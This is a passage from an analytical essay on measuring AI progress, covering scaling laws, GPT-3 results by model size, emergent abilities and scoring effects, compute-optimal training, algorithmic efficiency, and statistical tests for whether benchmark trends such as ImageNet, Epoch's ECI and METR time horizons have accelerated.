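The formula puts the loss at about 2.3 for GPT-2's size and 1.6 for GPT-3's. In terms of probability, a model that typically gave the right token a 10% chance would now give it 20%. (The two levels depend on how a developer splits text into tokens, but the 70% doesn't.)

Brown and colleagues' results allow a rough check. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had one of 20.5. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the losses were about 3.58 and 3.02, which means GPT-3's loss was 84% of GPT-2's. The improvement may have been smaller partly because the text differed from what the models had trained on. Kaplan and colleagues had found that unfamiliar kinds of text add a roughly constant amount to the loss, which makes any proportional fall smaller.

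Under this law, steady gains need exponentially growing inputs. Cutting the loss by another 30% after GPT-3 would take another 117-fold increase in parameters, to about 20 trillion, and halving it would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Training compute would have to grow even more. Kaplan and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.050 for optimally allocated compute, which implies that halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

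A developer whose models double in size every four months would therefore cut the loss by about 15% each year. Despite the extremely fast growth in model size, progress would be steady on a log scale, and the absolute reduction in loss would shrink each year.

Under the law, though, faster growth in model size does produce faster improvement, which supports the case for acceleration. If model sizes went from doubling every 20 months to every four, as language models roughly did around 2018, the yearly cut in loss would rise from 3% to 15%. This assumes that developers also supplied about five times as much text for a model eight times as large. By the same reasoning, the slower growth between GPT-3 and PaLM, with a doubling about every 14 months, would have brought the yearly cut back to about 4%.

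The law describes a limited range of models and may not hold outside that range. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls such laws local and empirical, and includes a minimum loss in them because nobody can predict text perfectly. GPT-3 was a serious test of the law because it was far larger than any model used to derive it. Brown and colleagues found that loss followed the earlier trend for another hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight departure.

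### GPT-3's results at eight sizes

Users care about what a model can do, and lower loss improves some abilities much more than others. Brown and colleagues trained each of the eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens and gave them all the same tests, with worked examples in the input. One test, SuperGLUE, averages scores on eight language tasks. Another, cycled letters, requires the model to recover a word such as "inevitably" from "lyinevitab".

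| Parameters | Growth from the size above | SuperGLUE | Cycled letters | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 billion | – | 50.2 | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.35 billion | 2.8 times | 56.2 | 9.3% | 4.1% |
| 0.76 billion | 2.2 times | 56.8 | 10.7% | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.7 times | 60.0 | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 2.1 times | 64.3 | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5 times | 63.6 | 21.9% | 11.9% |
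| 13 billion | 1.9 times | 66.9 | 27.7% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 13.5 times | 73.2 | 37.9% | 100% |

The last step, to full size, is nearly four doublings, while the others are about one each, so gain per doubling is a fairer comparison. That gain was slightly smaller in the last step on both tests. SuperGLUE scores rose by about 2.5 points per doubling up to 13 billion parameters and by 1.7 after that. Scores on cycled letters rose by 3.4 points per doubling and then by 2.7.

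Addition scores, by contrast, rose by less than 2 points per doubling of parameters up to 6.7 billion, then by 44 points with less than one further doubling. That jump occurred in a model smaller than Turing-NLG, which Microsoft had already built. Three-digit addition jumped at a larger size, from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion.

The 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was almost the size of GPT-2, so comparing it with the largest version shows roughly how much a hundredfold increase in size improved performance. Scores rose by 13 points on SuperGLUE, 23 on cycled letters and 95 on two-digit addition. On the first round of the test whose examples people had written to fool language models, they rose by only 4 points, from 32.5% to 36.8%, and guessing gives about 33%. No version could spell words backwards. The progress that came with more parameters therefore depended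 on the task.

### How scoring can create a jump

Brown and colleagues counted a sum as correct only if the whole answer was right, so the chance of a correct sum is the product of the chances of getting each digit right. The table shows the same calculation for a task with ten independent steps.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
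| 0.95 | 60% |

Accuracy per step rises by 5 points each time, but the score rises by 9, then 15, then 25. *Brain in a Vat*, a 2023 paper on what language models lack, notes that the improvement looks even more abrupt when researchers test only a few model sizes, because they see the low and high ends of the curve without the bend between them.

Schaeffer and colleagues, who explained many sudden abilities in this way, also made ordinary image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing suitable measures. Schaeffer put the claim strongly to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, saying that the mirage of sudden abilities existed only because of the choice of metric.

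GPT-3's addition scores suggest that this is too strong. If every answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability, its accuracy per digit is the cube root of its score. That accuracy rises from 27% to 49% over the nearly six doublings up to 6.7 billion parameters, and then from 49% to 82% with the next doubling. The scoring rule makes the jump look sharper, but a large jump remains without it. The calculation is crude because digits in a sum are not independent. However, assuming three digits favors Schaeffer's argument, since about half the sums have only two digits, and using two would leave a larger jump.

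The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises similar objections. It finds that jumps remain in several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet, whatever the measure. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues defined a sudden improvement in their survey of a large collection of tests. A model family's improvement had to be at least 100 times the median difference between neighbouring sizes. By my calculation from GPT-3's scores, two-digit addition fails at only about 33 times the median, while three-digit addition passes at about 320 times.

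The order in which abilities appear may still be predictable. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports that improvement began at a certain level of loss, even when the researchers scored models by the squared error of their probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some sudden jumps in ability but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in the loss on individual examples and in a model's internal representations during a single training run.

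Even a real jump in a benchmark score as models grow doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress is accelerating. If loss falls steadily and each ability appears at a different level of loss, scores on individual benchmarks will jump at different times while the average over many benchmarks rises smoothly. Brown and colleagues' average over 42 benchmarks rose fairly smoothly with model size, although they warned against treating it as a rigorous measure.

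### Why parameter count alone misleads

A larger model trained on too little text can do worse than a smaller one trained on more. The cost of training depends on both, and a common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. To predict one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

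With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any added compute to make the model larger. Given ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

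"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes part of its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so a model measured partway through had not yet gone through the final, smaller adjustments. This made training on a moderate amount of text look less effective than it was. Many of their models were also much smaller than those in the later paper, with under 100 million parameters.

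Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with about the same compute budget as the lab's earlier model, Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
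| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla outperformed all three larger models on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

The result also changes how to interpret the 117-fold growth in parameters from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Brown and colleagues had followed Kaplan's analysis in training very large models on relatively few tokens. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the compute formula becomes *C* = 120*N*², and GPT-3's compute could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. That model would have been 34 times the size of GPT-2 and, if Hoffmann and colleagues are right, better than GPT-3. So a factor of more than three in the 117-fold increase came from a way of dividing compute between parameters and tokens that researchers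 later abandoned.

Training compute is a better guide to performance than model size, but it isn't sufficient on its own. Megatron-Turing NLG used nearly 1.5 times as much compute as Chinchilla and performed worse.

### Better methods as a saving in compute

Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that by 2019 a network could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had used in 2012, which means the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Better methods reduced both the number of passes through the training images and the number of operations per image. The 44-fold figure depends on how efficiently AlexNet was originally trained. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes, the saving would have been 30-fold. Either figure is well above the roughly 11-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law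 would give over seven years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% range of 2 to 22 months. The central estimate means that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, but the range runs from 1.5 to 64. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image recognition is similar, with a halving time of nine months.

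Ho and colleagues' estimate, extended over 2014 to 2023, implies a compute saving of about 22,000-fold, while actual training compute grew about a millionfold. They did not directly observe a saving that large, and they warn that some methods help only at certain scales. With Kaplan's exponent for compute, a 22,000-fold saving would lower the loss by about 39%, and a millionfold increase in compute would halve it.

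Ho and colleagues also tested for acceleration by letting the rate of improvement change at a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Methods improved faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017 and usually marginal for the other years. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they acknowledged that they could easily have missed a smaller one with their data.

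Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale using scores on 38 benchmarks. Their estimates of efficiency gains are higher than those of earlier work, though they describe the results as broadly consistent with it. Part of the difference may arise because the 2024 study covers only improvements in the main stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, while benchmark scores also improve with later training and better ways of using a finished model.

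### Compute spent on answering

A trained model also uses compute when it answers, about 2*N* operations for each token it reads or writes, where *N* is its number of parameters. For GPT-3, that is 350 billion operations per token, or 3.5 × 10¹³ for a 100-token answer. If GPT-3 wrote 10,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before answering, it would use about 100 times as much compute, with no change in its size or training compute.

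Reasoning models, which developers have released since September 2024, work this way. For a mixture-of-experts model, *N* counts only the active parameters. Kimi K3 has about three-fifths as many active parameters as GPT-3, but if it generates 10,000 tokens where GPT-3 generated 100, it uses about 60 times as much compute per answer.

The same GPT-3 model scored very differently depending on how many examples its prompt contained. It solved 3.7% of the cycled-letters problems with only an instruction, 21.7% with one worked example, and 37.9% with a hundred. The 34-point gain from adding examples is larger than the 23-point gain from growing the model from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. Examples give the model information as well as more text to process, so the extra compute doesn't explain the whole gain.

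The 2*N* rule also leaves out the compute used to refer back to earlier text, which grows with the length of that text. Applying the formula in Kaplan and colleagues to GPT-3's dimensions, this adds a little over 1% to the compute per token at the model's full input length of 2,048 tokens. It would add about two-thirds for a model of the same shape with 100,000 tokens of earlier text. A fair comparison of two models therefore requires knowing how much text each one processed and generated to get its score, which neither the parameter count nor the training compute shows.

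## Telling a single jump from a faster trend

AlexNet's 9.4-point gain on ImageNet in 2012 could have been a lucky jump ahead of an unchanged trend or the start of a faster one. Nobody could have known which at the time, because only later results could show the difference.

### Three patterns

The table shows three invented ways for a score to rise by 15 points in six years.

| Pattern | Gain in each of the six years |
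|---|---|
| Jump, then the old slope | 2, 2, 2, 5, 2, 2 |
| Lasting change of slope | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 |
| Continuous curvature | 1.5, 1.9, 2.3, 2.7, 3.1, 3.5 |

One equation covers both patterns that change at a particular date *T*:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *δJ* + *γK*.

Here *y* is the score and *b* is the old rate. *J* is 0 before *T* and 1 from then on, so *δ* is the size of a jump. *K* is 0 up to *T* and then counts the years since, so *γ* is the change in the rate. Only a positive *γ* means acceleration. If the rate changes continuously rather than at *T*, the equation is *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*², and the rate changes by 2*c* every year.

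A jump and a change of slope can also happen together. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected histories of many technologies, including aircraft speed records. The Fairey Delta 2's 1956 record was 19 years ahead of the earlier trend, and the records then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16.

Showing that a jump left the trend unchanged requires at least two results before the jump, to establish the old rate, and at least one after it, to show that progress returned to that rate. Showing a lasting change of slope requires at least two results on each side of the change. Three on each side is a more sensible minimum, because a line fits any two points exactly, so two results don't show how much results usually vary around the trend.

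A long record matters most for estimating curvature. If results come once a year with the same scatter, having twelve instead of six makes the estimate of *c* about six times as precise. On a short record, quite different curves can look alike. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares a curve that levels off with an exponential fitted by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. The two curves give similar projections up to about July 2026 and diverge after that.

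A curved trend can also look like a series of jumps. When AI Impacts assumed a linear or exponential trend in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876, it found eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years of progress. It found none when it used a suitable hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than any exponential.

### AlexNet's jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years early it came. It divides the latest gain by the earlier yearly rate to find how many years the gain would have taken at the old pace, then subtracts the years that actually passed. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, the gain would have taken 100 years at the old pace, so the jump was 95 years.

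For AlexNet, the earlier rate comes from a single interval, the fall from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. On the raw scale, the jump is

9.4 / 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9 years.

The same calculation on two other scales gives larger jumps.

| Scale | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Jump | 2012 error needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 years | None low enough |
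| Log | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 years | 9.7% |
| Reciprocal | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 years | 13.3% |

These round to the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts reported. It counts only jumps of more than ten years as substantial, so AlexNet did not qualify on any scale.

The ten-year threshold suits histories that run for centuries better than a competition in its third year. AlexNet could not have reached it on the raw scale, because even a program that made no mistakes would have gained only 25.8 points, a jump of 9.75 years. A finding of "no ten-year jump" is therefore weak evidence about whether AlexNet surprised people who followed the contest.

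A bigger weakness is that the baseline rests on only two contests. If the 2010 winner had scored 27.2% instead of 28.2%, the earlier rate would have been 1.4 points a year, and AlexNet's jump on the reciprocal scale would have been 10.1 years, just over the threshold. The change of categories between those two contests could easily have moved the error by a point. AI Impacts called the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". In its wider collection, it found 88 jumps of at least ten years but judged only 20 to be clear departures from an established trend.

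After one jump, AI Impacts keeps its old expectation for the future, and it normally recognises a faster trend only when a second surprising gain follows. This rule is sensible, but it makes the years after 2012 more important than AlexNet's own result in judging whether progress sped up.

### A line and a curve through the later results

If the winning ImageNet error had returned to its 2010–2011 pace on the log scale after AlexNet, it would have been about 10.5% in 2017. It was 2.25%. On that scale, the error therefore fell faster after AlexNet than before it, rather than dropping once and returning to the old slope, provided that the single 2010–2011 interval gives the old slope correctly.

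The six winning errors from 2012 to 2017 share a dataset, so they allow a fairer estimate of the later rate. Let *t* be the number of years from the middle of the period, so that *t* runs from −2.5 in 2012 to 2.5 in 2017. The straight line with the smallest total of squared misses is

ln *e* = −2.88 − 0.419*t*.

The error rate fell by about 0.42 a year on the log scale (standard error 0.036), a drop of about 34% each year. AlexNet's gain of 0.453 was about one year of progress at this later pace, so it looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single jump.

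The evidence for a lasting acceleration in 2012 is weaker than it seems because the earlier rate comes from only two results. Individual results differ from the later trend line by about 0.15, so a rate calculated from two of them is uncertain by about 0.15 × √2 ≈ 0.21. The later rate exceeds the earlier one by 0.33, which is only about 1.5 times the combined uncertainty. The contest results alone therefore favour a lasting acceleration without establishing it. A longer record of image recognition before 2010 would help far more than refining the statistics.

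Whether the rate changed again within the six years is a test for curvature. Adding a squared term gives

ln *e* = −2.98 − 0.419*t* + 0.032*t*².

The positive last term means the downward slope flattens. On this curve, the yearly fall slowed from 0.58 at the start of the period to 0.26 at the end.

The *t*-value of the squared term, its size divided by its standard error, is

0.0319 / 0.0215 ≈ 1.5.

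Fitting three numbers to six results leaves three degrees of freedom, so the *t*-value must exceed about 3.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Steady progress with random scatter would produce a value of 1.5 or more, in either direction, about 23% of the time. The 95% range for the squared term even includes a speed-up in which the yearly fall grew from 0.24 to 0.60, so six results are too few to show whether the pace changed.

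The contest ended in 2017. If it had run for two more years with the same curvature and scatter, the *t*-value would have been about 3.1, above the required 2.6.

This test assumes that a log scale is the right one, that perfect accuracy was possible, and that each year's deviation from the trend is random, similar in size and independent of the others. Two of these assumptions are doubtful. If we subtract 1% from the error rates to allow for errors in the answer key, a figure close to the earlier estimate, the *t*-value falls to 0.7.

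Independence is harder to defend, because each year's teams started from the previous year's winning methods, so an entry that got ahead of the trend pulled later entries ahead too. At the extreme, each year's deviation from the trend carries over in full, and only the yearly falls are independent. The falls were 0.34, 0.56, 0.63, 0.18 and 0.28. They average 0.40 with a standard error of 0.085, more than twice the uncertainty of the fitted line, and a test for a trend in them gives a *t*-value of only 0.8. The truth is probably between full independence and full carryover, and the evidence for a slowdown is weak in either case.

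### Searching for a breakpoint

A breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend changes slope. For each possible date, an analyst fits one line to the earlier results and another to the later ones, then keeps the date with the smallest total squared error. The *F*-statistic measures how much two lines improve on one, adjusted for their extra fitted parameters. The same six ImageNet results allow three possible breaks with at least two points on each side.

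| Break after | Yearly fall before | Yearly fall after | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 2014 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 8.0 |
| 2015 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 3.0 |

The lines fit best with a break after 2014, and the error rate falls about half as fast afterwards. But the later line starts in 2015 with an error about 18% lower than the earlier line predicts for that year, so the best-fitting description of these years is a jump combined with a slowdown. Someone who saw only Microsoft's 2015 result might well have concluded that progress was accelerating.

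None of these results is statistically significant, because with so few points *F* would have to reach 19. For a date fixed in advance, steady progress would produce an *F* of 8 or more about 11% of the time. Trying three dates and reporting the best raises that figure to as much as 33%.

This is the main hazard of breakpoints, and economists have studied it for decades. In the lecture *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) distinguishes the classic test, which assumes a known break date, from modern tests that search for one and so need a much higher threshold. Even the corrected thresholds can mislead, because they rely on plenty of data, and AI trends often rest on a few dozen models or fewer. Hansen's example uses about 200 quarterly figures for American economic growth. The corrected test gave a 0.8% probability that a break so strong would appear by chance. When Hansen ran the same search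 on many simulated series without a break, the probability rose to 10.6%.

Hansen also advises against looking for breaks in the first or last 15% of a series, since a line fitted to a few points at either end is unreliable. People usually want to know about the latest stretch, but these tests have little power to detect a change there, so failing to find a recent acceleration is weak evidence that none has happened.

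The start and end dates can matter as much as the choice of break. The result of the curvature test is different for each starting year.

| Years included | Change in the yearly fall, per year | *t*-value | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2017 | +0.007 | 0.3 | Speeding up |
| 2012–2017 | −0.064 | 1.5 | Slowing |
| 2013–2017 | −0.143 | 2.9 | Slowing |

Starting in 2010 includes the slow first year, which balances the slow finish. Starting in 2013 leaves out AlexNet and makes the slowdown look most convincing, but even then the *t*-value is 2.9, below the 4.3 required with so few points. Starting in 2012 is reasonable because the categories changed before then. An analyst without such a reason should report results for several starting years.

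Many charts of AI progress include only record-setting models. Records can never go down, so a lucky score stays on the chart until another model beats it. More importantly, the series ends at the latest record. If the best score has not moved for a year, the chart leaves out that year, and a line through the records won't show the slowdown. Extending the last record to the present date avoids this.

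Uneven release dates also make breaks harder to judge. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments, with a separate model carrying the experiments out. Its "compute multiplier" is the computing time the best human expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the AI model needs. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards, and the chance of so strong a break appearing in a steady trend was below 0.1%. But the fit includes six models from the two and a half years before the break and ten from the roughly nine months after the model that marks it. The earlier doubling time is therefore uncertain, with a 95% range of 6.6 to 54 months.

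The date of the break is also uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the search on randomly redrawn tasks and runs, the break fell on 11 December 2025 in 48% of cases and usually on the date of a nearby release in the rest. They let the date vary when calculating the range for the later doubling time, which was 1.7–5.0 months. Fixing the date would have narrowed the range to 2.3–4.8 months and made the result look more certain than it is.

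As a check, they also scored the same runs by the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time. On that measure they found no significant break, and performance doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both results can be true because the best model, Opus 5.5, reached the experts' level in less than half the time, but its final scores were only 14% better than theirs. The acceleration was in how quickly models reached a good answer, which would not be clear from a headline about "research ability".

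### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues, whose 2025 paper places models on a single capability scale, simulated an acceleration to test how long it would take to detect. In the simulation, capability rises at a steady rate until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. One set-up has 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers add random noise to the scores and discard those very close to 0 or 100%.

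They then estimated the capabilities from the benchmark scores alone, as if the true values were unknown. They fitted two connected line segments to the estimates for the leading models, without fixing in advance where the slope changed. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor. In the base case, they detected the doubling about three months after it began.

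Noise delayed detection the most. Raising it from half to four times the base level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection came 27% sooner when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little, with a fourfold speed-up detected only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

Detecting an acceleration in three months is encouraging, but it depends on a steady supply of comparable results. At 60 models a year, three months brings about 15 new ones, whereas ImageNet would have needed 15 years to produce as many winners. The simulation also used the kind of sharp break that the method assumes. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, acknowledges in its summary that real accelerations may be more gradual and need other methods to detect.

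False alarms are a more serious limitation. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a prior probability of 20% to about 40%. The researchers recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to prompt further investigation, and that seems right.

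### A procedure for checking a claim

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes three steps for recognising a large increase in the pace of AI progress: quantify progress, set a baseline trend, and determine whether a model breaks it. A single model can reveal a jump but not a lasting change of rate, so checking a claim of acceleration requires a few more models.

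1. Fix the measure, the scale and the starting date before calculating any rates.
2. Collect every comparable result up to the present, including years without a record. Look for at least three results on each side of the supposed change.
3. Estimate the earlier rate and its uncertainty. If it rests on one interval, treat any jump measured against it as a rough guess.
4. Divide the surprising gain by the earlier rate and subtract the time that passed, to see how many years early it came.
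5. Estimate the later rate from the results that follow the jump, without counting the jump itself. If the old rate has returned, there was no acceleration.
6. Compare a straight line, a line with a break and a smooth curve. If the data suggested the date of the break, simulate steady progress and run the same search on it, to see how often it finds a break that strong.
7. Repeat the test with other reasonable scales, starting dates and error floors, and without the newest one or two results. If the direction changes, the data do not yet settle the question.

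## Applying the tests to AI progress since 2023

The evidence that AI progress has sped up since 2023 comes mostly from two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, and METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete. Neither has a fixed maximum, and each covers far more systems than the list of ImageNet contest winners.

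### How the two measures work

A school mathematics test can't separate today's leading models, and research problems could not have separated the models of 2023, which would all have scored close to zero. The ECI links such tests through the models that took more than one of them. It builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, who assume that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

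Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The next table shows the expected scores on two invented benchmarks with *a* = 0.2.

| Model's ability | Easy benchmark (*b* = 125) | Hard benchmark (*b* = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 2% |
| 140 | 95% | 12% |
| 150 | 99% | 50% |

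The two stronger models get nearly the same score on the easy benchmark but clearly different scores on the hard one. A computer adjusts every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if they took different tests, as long as models in between took both kinds.

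The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so Epoch AI sets them by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. On any one benchmark, equal increases in ability correspond to equal increases in log-odds.

To measure time horizons, METR has people with the relevant skills do a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results. The chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people a time *t* is roughly

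1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. These are the times that people need, and the model may work much faster or slower. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the horizon, so that going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as much as going from 5 to 10 hours.

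### The break of April 2024

In December 2025 Epoch AI tested whether the ECI had changed pace. It selected the 17 models that had set a record, out of 149 from the previous four years, and compared how well one straight line and two connected lines fitted their scores. The two lines fitted best with a bend on 8 April 2024, where the rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, which Epoch AI called a 90% acceleration. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

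Epoch AI tested the result by repeating the fit on sets of models drawn at random from its data. The speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the date of the bend from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fit better than one in 80 to 90% of the resampled sets, depending on the penalty for extra parameters. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence, since the simulations by Ho and colleagues showed that searches of this kind often produce false positives.

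The earlier rate is less certain than the later one. Only six of the 17 record-setters came before the bend, and three of those six appeared within eight weeks, around the end of 2021. The scores of these older models are also very rough. For example, Epoch AI puts DeepMind's Gopher at 104, with an interval from 82 to 110.

Epoch AI noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of these on 12 September 2024, five months after the bend and just outside the range of plausible dates. The method may explain the mismatch, because it fits two connected lines, which cannot show a jump. If progress jumped in September and then continued at a steeper slope, the closest fit would start the steeper line before September.

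A misdated score may have contributed. The data list Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024. A later table from Epoch AI lists the May version of that model at 127.2 and the September version at 132.7. If the December analysis attached the September version's score to the May date, it dated the improvement four months too early.

### Eight curves and four measures

The December analysis did not test smooth curves, so it could not distinguish a sudden bend from gradual acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight candidate curves.

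| Candidate | Formula | What happens to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can differ between the groups, with a jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
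| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | Rises at a pace that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Rises by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Grows without limit as the date *t*₀ approaches |

A flexible curve can always follow past results closely, so Epoch AI judged the candidate curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added one more model to the fit, predicted again, and repeated this through the rest of the data. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the following six months.

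Epoch AI applied this test to four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks using the same kind of formula as the ECI, but applied to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. The fourth was a similar index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

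The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The reasoning split gave the best forecasts across them. It has a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The study is therefore much better evidence that progress sped up than about how it will continue.

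Holding data back does not remove all hindsight. By April 2026 everyone knew that reasoning models had done well, but a forecaster in June 2024 would probably not have proposed a separate line for them. This weakens the case for the reasoning split more than the case for acceleration, because smooth curves that use no information about reasoning models also beat the single line.

The result also held when Epoch AI used only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases of three companies, or the best score available on each day. Using daily values prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

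On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark may be unusual because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real change of pace could easily have gone undetected.

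### A steeper line that stays straight

By September 2026, Epoch AI had enough results to fit separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The groups differ by both a jump and a change of slope. The line for reasoning models begins at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the other line is at about 132.6. That 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been. The jump accounts for roughly a quarter of that gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024, which supports the idea that the connected lines in the December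 study dated the change too early.

A rise from 6 to 14 points a year is one acceleration. Progress is still accelerating only if the rate is still rising. The curvature test used on the ImageNet results can check this on the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's table. In the best-fitting curve, the rate rises from about 12 points a year to 16, but the *t*-value of the squared term is 1.05, short of the 2.2 required with 13 results. Steady progress with random scatter would produce a value at least as far from zero as 1.05 about a third of the time. The test cannot rule out further acceleration, since the 95% range for the yearly change in the rate runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 8.

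GPT-6 Astra allows a small test of the straight line, because OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026, two days after the date of Epoch AI's data. The line predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch AI's page on the model lists a score of 167, which is within that range.

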